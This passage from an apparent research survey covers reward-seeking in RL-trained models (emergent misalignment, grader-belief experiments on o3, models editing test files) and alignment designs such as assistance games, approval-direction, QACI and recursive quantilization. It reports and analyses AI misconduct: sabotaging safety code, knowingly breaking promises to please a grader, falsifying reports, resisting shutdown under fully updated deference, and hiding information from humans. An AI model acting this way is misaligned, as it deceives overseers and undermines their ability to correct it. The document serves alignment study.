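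Anthropic's late-2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research.

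This sabotage earned the model no reward, so a desire for reward does not easily explain it. The model may have learned something broader about what sort of system it was. Consistent with this, the harm outside the coding tasks fell sharply when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer went against what its developers seemed to want. Since the researchers supplied the knowledge and picked the tasks, the study does not show how often ordinary training produces this result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of the effect outside a company's production training, including in Olmo-7b, a small open model.

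### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the prediction in the middle column of the table above. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behavior changes too.

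Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents covered only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so a model could not copy behavior from them.

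Another difficulty is that a model that learns its grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy to believe the reverse. Let *p* be how often the model uses double quotation marks when it believes that the grader wants them and leadership does not, and *q* how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

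$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm lets the researchers compare a rare feature with a common one.

They first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

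The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style, both directions of preference, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They included European law as a control because a model has little reason to consider it when choosing quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any belief about what someone wants. The increase was clear on two of the four sets the researchers examined most closely and uncertain on the other two.

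They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership demands honesty. The other condition reversed this:

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
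|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and called its own plan deception before carrying it out. The same pattern appeared in a separate test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late version's honesty in the last condition therefore depended largely on its belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

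The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

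These results count against a strong form of Turner's view, in which trained models have only habits that ignore the grader, but they do not show that the models cared about the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues never offered a model the choice between a good verdict from the grader and a higher reward. Their measure also cannot distinguish a final goal from a means to one. As OpenAI explains in its post on the study, a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification.

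The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, on fairly short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises than before, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the forum user vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji did not find the effect. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning did not make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that the method needed extensive adjustment, and that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents had not worked.

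Other evidence suggests that models track their graders without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5. Researchers found internal activity related to graders that the model did not express in words, and this activity grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, but a model can use knowledge of its grader without having the grader's approval as its goal.

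### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

An account of how training selects traits could help to predict when reward-seeking will appear. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In a simple case where an output's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, one small step of training changes the average level of a trait *s* by

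$$\Delta E[s] \approx \eta\, \operatorname{Cov}(s, r),$$

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward *r* rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's outputs consider what the grader wants, and these earn 0.2 more reward on average. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the trait spreads. If only 1% of outputs have the trait, the covariance is about 0.002 and it spreads 25 times more slowly at first. A trait can also spread without causing any reward, if it tends to accompany something that does. The researchers confirmed the basic pattern in a small artificial model, where traits that went with reward became more common and traits that went against it became rarer.

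Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that until now have mostly been verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

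A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a habit that works only there or by asking what the grader wants, which works everywhere. Asking starts out a million times less likely. Each round of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment by 1.02, and there are 1,000 rounds in total. With *N* environments, each habit gets 1,000/*N* rounds of strengthening, while asking gets all 1,000. The final odds in favor of asking are

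$$10^{-6} \times 1.02^{\,1000 - 1000/N}.$$

| Number of environments | Odds of asking what the grader wants, against using the local habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | About 1 to 50 |
| 10 | About 55 to 1 |

Spreading the same training over more environments turns a very rare strategy into the dominant one. This assumes that what the model learns about asking in one environment carries over to the others. If it had to relearn the strategy in each environment, asking would have no advantage. Sincerely wanting to do what the developers intend would also work in many environments, so the calculation alone does not favor reward-seeking over this motive.

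In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training also made reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. The amount of variety needed followed a regular mathematical relationship with that initial probability. Real training differs from both models in many ways. In the o3 run, reward-seeking grew as training continued, which fits the prediction, but the researchers did not compare more and less varied training of the same length.

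Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that score about as highly as possible in training, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to emerge rather than one of the others. It also argues that inoculation prompting could bring the intended motive close to the same score. If the developers permit a trick during training, a model that wants to follow their wishes can use it just as a reward-seeker would.

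Without some such step, varied training may fail to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal, which is a common reason for using it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right instead. Its trainers could correct this by putting the coin elsewhere, because an agent that ignored the coin would then lose reward. But moving the coin would not expose an agent that worked out each time what the grader was rewarding. That agent would score as well as one that wanted the coin if the grader were always correct, and better if the grader made any mistakes.

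## Designs meant to keep the goal fixed as the successor grows

Since varied training may not correct a wrong goal, some researchers try to specify in advance what a successor's goal should refer to. Four questions help to compare their designs:

- Does the successor have a reason to seize the signal that stands for value?
- Does it have a reason to influence the person it serves?
- Does the reference to that person's values survive a change in the successor's world model?
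- Would the successor build the same reference into its own successors?

An observation-utility agent does not tamper with its reward signal, and it keeps its goal when it builds a successor, but someone must first specify that goal. An indifferent agent may build agents that have a motive to influence the person it serves, even though it has no such motive itself.

### Uncertainty about what the human wants

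In a *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game, also called an *assistance game*, a human and a robot both earn the reward

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta),$$

where *s* is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot has a prior over its possible values and learns from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

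Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot learns that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

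Human behavior is only evidence about $\theta$, which never changes, so the robot gains nothing by seizing a reward button or making the human easier to please. Its uncertainty about $\theta$ also gives it a reason to let the human switch it off. Suppose the farm machine assigns a 60% chance that the farmer would value draining a marsh at 10, and a 40% chance that the value would be −20. Draining it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the machine proposes the plan and waits, the farmer will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

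Yudkowsky's objection to relying on this appears in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI thinks that one of two very different utility functions is right and that humans know which. Its options might score as follows under the right function:

| What the AI does | Score |
|---|---|
| Pursues a compromise between the two functions | 40 |
| Shuts down and lets humans pursue the right one | 60 |
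| Avoids shutdown, studies humans until it knows which is right, then pursues it | 95 |

The AI would rather shut down than compromise, but it would most prefer to resist shutdown and learn. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and because it can foresee this, it may resist from the start. Making the AI believe that human behavior is no evidence of which function is right doesn't help. The AI was willing to defer only because it expected humans to act on the right function, and if they do, the AI can learn that function from their behavior.

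Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI ends up with the right function, resisting shutdown is the right choice by the humans' own values. They attribute the harm to a prior that excludes that function. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is uncertain only about the color. The defenders are right about the fault, but people wanted a working off switch partly to protect against faults like this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. Arbital adds that the AI would also resist any attempt to correct the prior.

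Even with a correct prior, deference depends on who knows more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code fits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
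|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. A successor gets closer to this position as it learns, so it defers only while it lacks information that the human has.

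*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goals might still hide information from them. It may need to send a message. For example, a machine that can communicate with a farmer only through gauges might blank one to show that a pump has failed. It may want to see what the human chooses without the information, because the choice reveals a preference. Or it may expect the human to make fewer mistakes with less to consider. The second reason disappears if the human can state their preferences. These results show that a shared goal does not guarantee openness, though they are less worrying than manipulation because the assistant is trying to help.

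Assistance games were long too hard to solve except in tiny examples. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant learned to predict both the goal and the human's next action, and used those predictions to plan. With a simulated human, it built about 26% of each house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

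The experiment shows that assistance games can work at a much larger scale, but it doesn't test the main objection. The researchers drew the training and test houses from the same collection, so the assistant had a suitable prior, and they calculated its reward from the true plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. This would remove the assistant's motive to fool the user, but it could then gain by fooling the judge.

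Work from 2026 mostly makes the learning faster or more realistic. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a human who acts to teach, and a robot that expects to be taught, can settle the goal in one step. The robot's uncertainty, and the deference that depends on it, would then end almost immediately. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant that start without a common language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a conversational assistant should ask a question, and tests the assistant on simulated users designed to differ from its model of them.

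*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the human's message. The assistant could then respond to the command itself, without having to infer that its plan was bad.

None of this makes $\theta$ meaningful after the robot changes its world model. The parameter scores states, so a robot that replaces its description of those states needs a translation like de Blanc's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper problem that the robot can be uncertain about which utility function the human has, but must assume that the human has one.

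### Choosing what the human would approve

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the report on eliciting latent knowledge, proposed *approval-directed agents*. At each step, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{the overseer's considered rating of } a].$$

In an approval-directed agent, the human does the job that the scoring box does in an observation-utility agent. The agent predicts the human's judgement while it is choosing, and doesn't plan to receive high ratings later. An approval-directed farm machine wouldn't give the farmer a drug that makes the farmer easier to please tomorrow, because the farmer would now rate that as a terrible action. A machine that serves the farmer's present preferences wouldn't give the drug either, but it makes its own long-term plans, whereas an approval-directed machine relies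 on the farmer's foresight.

In 2025, Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind tested MONA, a training method based on a similar principle. It rewards each step according to a supervisor's opinion of that step instead of the step's later results. In a small simulated world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could push extra boxes into a hole. The MONA agent left the camera alone and pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

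The main objection is that people cannot judge the actions of a much more capable agent. *The Pointers Problem* calls a version of this the problem of siren worlds, in which a search for options that look good to people will find ones that look good for the wrong reasons. The more options the agent considers, the more likely it is that the top-rated option is rated highly because of a mistake.

Christiano responds by giving the overseer more help. In *iterated amplification*, the standard is the answer a person would give with help from other people, who have the same kind of help themselves. This would be more promising if, as Armstrong hypothesizes, there are no indescribable hellworlds, meaning that every terrible plan has some flaw that could be explained to a person, who would then reject the plan. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* doubts this, because people with enough time to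 reflect might notice important flaws that no debate of manageable length would reveal.

An approval-directed agent would pass its design on to a successor only if the overseer approved. To judge that, the overseer would have to understand the successor, and would need an explanation in familiar terms if the successor used unfamiliar concepts.

### Asking an idealized or counterfactual human

Another approach is to define the goal in terms of a person or society that the successor cannot reach. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is what people would want if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. Demski's imaginary society, which a copy of the AI might take over, was an attempt to implement CEV. But according to Arbital, CEV does not look like something anyone could write down as a simple rule, so it is more a description of a goal than a design.

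Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) is more precise. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the AI exists, a person receives a computer file of random data, the "question". After a fixed interval, such as a day, they save another file, the "answer".
2. The AI locates both files in its model of the world.
3. For any other question, the AI works out what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained that question instead.
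4. An answer can request another interval with a new question, so the person can in effect work on a problem for thousands of days. The last answer is a utility function, which the AI maximizes.

Bostrom's sealed envelope fixes people's values in the past, where the successor cannot change them, but the successor cannot use it to answer new questions. QACI lets the AI put any question to the person in the past, including one about soil microbes undiscovered at the time. The long random file that QACI uses should also be easier to find than "soil health" after the AI's theory of physics changes. If there are several copies of the file, its contents can be recovered from any one of them, as with a natural latent.

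An AI could not simulate that person's day exactly, so it would have to guess the answers, and small errors could build up over thousands of intervals. Some questions could also mislead or manipulate the person. If the person asked for a simulation of the AI, a copy of the AI might take control of the answers, as in Demski's imaginary society. A defender can reply that the interval takes place in an ordinary room, where the designers' rules could forbid such simulations. That makes a takeover less likely, but safety then depends on the person following the rules in every interval.

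### Finding the concept and retargeting the search

Wentworth proposes to find the goal inside the successor, whereas QACI defines it outside. A capable AI may contain a general search method that takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. If researchers could locate both this method and the AI's internal representation of a concept such as "what the user wants", they could use that concept as the search's goal. They would not have to define the concept, because the AI would already have learned it.

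The result would resemble an observation-utility agent. If the target were "healthy soil", the AI would not value a high reading on a soil test for its own sake, and it would want any successor it built to pursue the same target. But if researchers mistakenly chose "soil that the farmer calls healthy", the AI would have reasons to deceive the farmer.

The reader of *The Plan* who argued that people's values develop in ways specific to human minds concluded that the target would have to be something like CEV. The reader doubts that an AI would form this concept without being taught it, and finds it hard to imagine how people would point the search at it even if they did teach it. One answer is a less ambitious target, such as following instructions as the user means them. The AI needs to understand what users mean in order to talk to them. But this target makes the AI depend again on a user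 it can influence.

The experiment that inserted a word's direction from one model into another is modest evidence for the plan, since the second model then reported seeing the thing the word names. But changing what a model reports is much easier than changing what it pursues, and the plan also requires a separate search process, which trained networks may not have. Wentworth describes the plan as one of a range of plans that all need a better theory of abstraction. In 2025 he moved his main effort from natural latents to looking for the next step in that theory, work he described as very exploratory.

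If the successor keeps learning, its concepts may split or disappear after the retargeting. Researchers would then have to retarget it again when it is more capable and might resist the change.

### Feedback with no final level

Each of these designs relies on something that nobody can correct later, such as a prior, a rating, an answer file or a target. Demski's agenda in *Learning Normativity* is to avoid relying on anything of this kind. His model is how children learn a language. They hear mistakes, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and even linguists can't state all the rules, yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly. Each source is evidence about correct usage, but none of them defines it.

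Demski wants AI systems to treat all human feedback in this way. A system might learn, for example, that its user's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "bad". It should also keep what it learned from labels when its concepts change. If it decides that "fruit" and "vegetable" are not useful categories, it should still use what people taught it with those words.

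The rule for interpreting feedback could be wrong. Designers who cannot write down a utility function can have the machine learn one, but they must then specify how it should learn. They can have it learn that too, but then they need a rule for learning how to learn. Demski hopes to handle all these levels at once with a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others.

The learner would also accept feedback on its reasoning. Ratings of results cannot distinguish "reward comes from the task" from "reward comes from the button", but a person who could see the reasoning could mark the second as a bad way to think. The learner would then have to become less confident in similar hypotheses too, which standard Bayesian learning does not ensure. Suppose the learner assigns 40% probability to a good hypothesis and 30% to each of two similar bad ones. If a person rules out one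 of the bad hypotheses, the probability of the other rises to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

To build such a learner, Demski starts with a *quantilizer*, an agent that optimizes only mildly because it doesn't fully trust its value function. It needs a "safe" distribution, a way of generating options that very rarely produces a catastrophe. It ranks the options by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction *f*. If an option from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability at most *c*, then

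$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{c}{f}.$$

For example, suppose 1 option in 10,000 is catastrophic and the agent picks at random from the best 1%. Out of 10,000 options, that leaves 100, at most one of which is catastrophic, so the risk is at most 1%. An ordinary maximizer would take the top option, which might be the catastrophic one.

In *recursive quantilization*, the agent chooses among question-answering systems. Each system can answer ordinary questions, propose a safe distribution of other systems, and propose a value function for judging them. Humans supply the first distribution and value function. The systems chosen in each round supply both for the next, until further rounds make no difference. The first round always applies human feedback literally, and systems in later rounds can interpret it more intelligently.

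*Recursive Quantilizers II* explains why Demski came to doubt this. The bound applies to a single round. If each of 100 rounds carries a risk of up to 1%, the bounds add up to 100% and guarantee nothing. If each round halved the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2%, but Demski has no argument that this would happen. One bad value function can also spoil every choice that depends on it. If only one system in a million fits the human feedback well enough, *f* has to be about one in a million, so the bound is useless unless catastrophic systems are even rarer. Demski expects them to be more common than that, because many coherent value systems differ from ours. One possible repair is to search only among small changes to a system that people already trust.

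In practice, if the process runs for too many rounds before people have given enough feedback, the system may also become sure that they are wrong about something important and ignore their later feedback. This problem is similar to fully updated deference.

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* questioned whether a system needs feedback at every level, since people can hardly give any at the higher ones. They doubted that any method would work at every level of ability, and preferred one that works well beyond human ability and fails visibly. For example, an AI could return to a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and people could then extend the list or repair the method. Demski replied that the system could generalize from feedback at lower levels. He added that an AI only slightly more capable than any human could shift people's values or steer safety research in subtle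 ways. The reviewer's approach is easier to build, but it depends on people noticing each failure in time.

### Locating the user in the physical world

Most of these designs assume that the successor already knows who its principal is. Kosoy's proposal, first called PreDCA and later *physicalist superimitation*, has the AI work this out. Its hypotheses describe the universe and which computations are running in it, and they give no special place to the AI's own sensors. The AI treats itself as one of these computations and proceeds in three steps:

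1. It looks for its *precursors*, agents whose choices determined whether it would exist.
2. It identifies which precursor is the user.
3. It infers the utility function that best explains the user's program as an agent, and maximizes it.

The AI takes the user's values from before it was switched on, when it could not influence them, and it has no reward signal to seize. Its utility function is defined over computations, which every hypothesis describes, so the AI can keep the same function when it changes its theory of physics. As a maximizer with a fixed goal, it would normally pass that goal on to a successor.

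The most serious danger is that the machine picks the wrong user. The farmer's grandparents are also precursors, since the machine wouldn't exist without them. If the machine thinks it might be in a simulation, whoever runs the simulation is a precursor too, and could try to get the machine to serve their values instead of the farmer's. Kosoy argues that simulations seem likely to an AI mainly when its hypotheses must explain its own observations, because a simulation can put the AI in a place that is easy to describe. A physical hypothesis gains little from this. The AI still needs a test that separates the user from other precursors, and the user's program still needs to resemble that of an agent with a utility function.

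In the original mathematics, the AI also cannot prefer that a computation not run, so it could not straightforwardly represent a user's wish to prevent suffering.

### Whether a growing mind has fixed values

Kosoy's AI is meant to recover a definite utility function from its user. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to doubt that values take this form. A friendship, for example, consists partly of noticing the friend in the street, shared memories, and activities that are better with the friend there. If someone lost all of these, it's hard to see what would remain of the friendship. Human values may therefore be spread through the whole mind, with no single part that a reference could pick out.

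New concepts create a further problem. Benson-Tilsen imagines a parliament that can still follow its rules perfectly but cannot understand a new technology, so power passes to whoever can. The same could happen in a mind. Suppose the farm machine always follows the farmer's judgement about crops and water, then starts to plan with concepts that the farmer's judgement doesn't cover. Something else will determine how the machine uses those concepts, and may come to direct most of what it does.

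Benson-Tilsen does not conclude that growing minds have no values. A commitment to parliamentary government, for example, can last through unforeseen changes because it is a commitment to a way of deciding. But nobody can list the outcomes it will favor without working through the decisions. If human values are like this, a mind's values may not stay well defined as a ranking of outcomes while it keeps gaining concepts. A successor could then preserve only the process by which people revise their values. This favors Demski's agenda over designs that recover a utility function once and maximize it.

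It may also suggest an answer to the problem of fully updated deference. Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that regards its own plans, and its reasons for thinking them good, as products of a flawed attempt to build a helper. Such an agent would expect its conclusions to be wrong in ways that more evidence would not fix. Arbital also says an AI would need some such belief about its own flaws, but reports no known way to formalize it. This is hard because an agent normally corrects any error it knows about and then trusts the result.

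The table assumes that the designers have built each system as intended:

| Design | Reason to seize the signal? | Reason to influence the human? | Does the reference survive a new world model? | Would the agent pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about preferences | No, because feedback is only evidence | Not to change values, but sometimes to hide information | Only with a translation of the possible preferences | Yes, including any errors in the prior |
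| Approval-direction | No | Not to change later opinions, but its search favors actions that look good | Only if people can understand the new concepts | Only if the overseer approves |
| Idealized or counterfactual human | No | Not a real one, but perhaps the hypothetical one | For QACI, if the AI can still find the files; CEV is not precise enough to tell | Yes |
| Retargeted search | No, if the target is the right concept | Depends on the target | Not reliably, because the concept may split or disappear | Yes, as it understands the target |
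| Recursive quantilization | Feedback on reasoning is meant to remove it | Feedback on reasoning is meant to remove it | It is meant to, by reinterpreting old feedback | Each round shapes the next, but errors can build up |
| Locating the user | No | No, because it uses values from before it was switched on | Yes, if every new model describes computations | Yes, including any mistake about who the user is |
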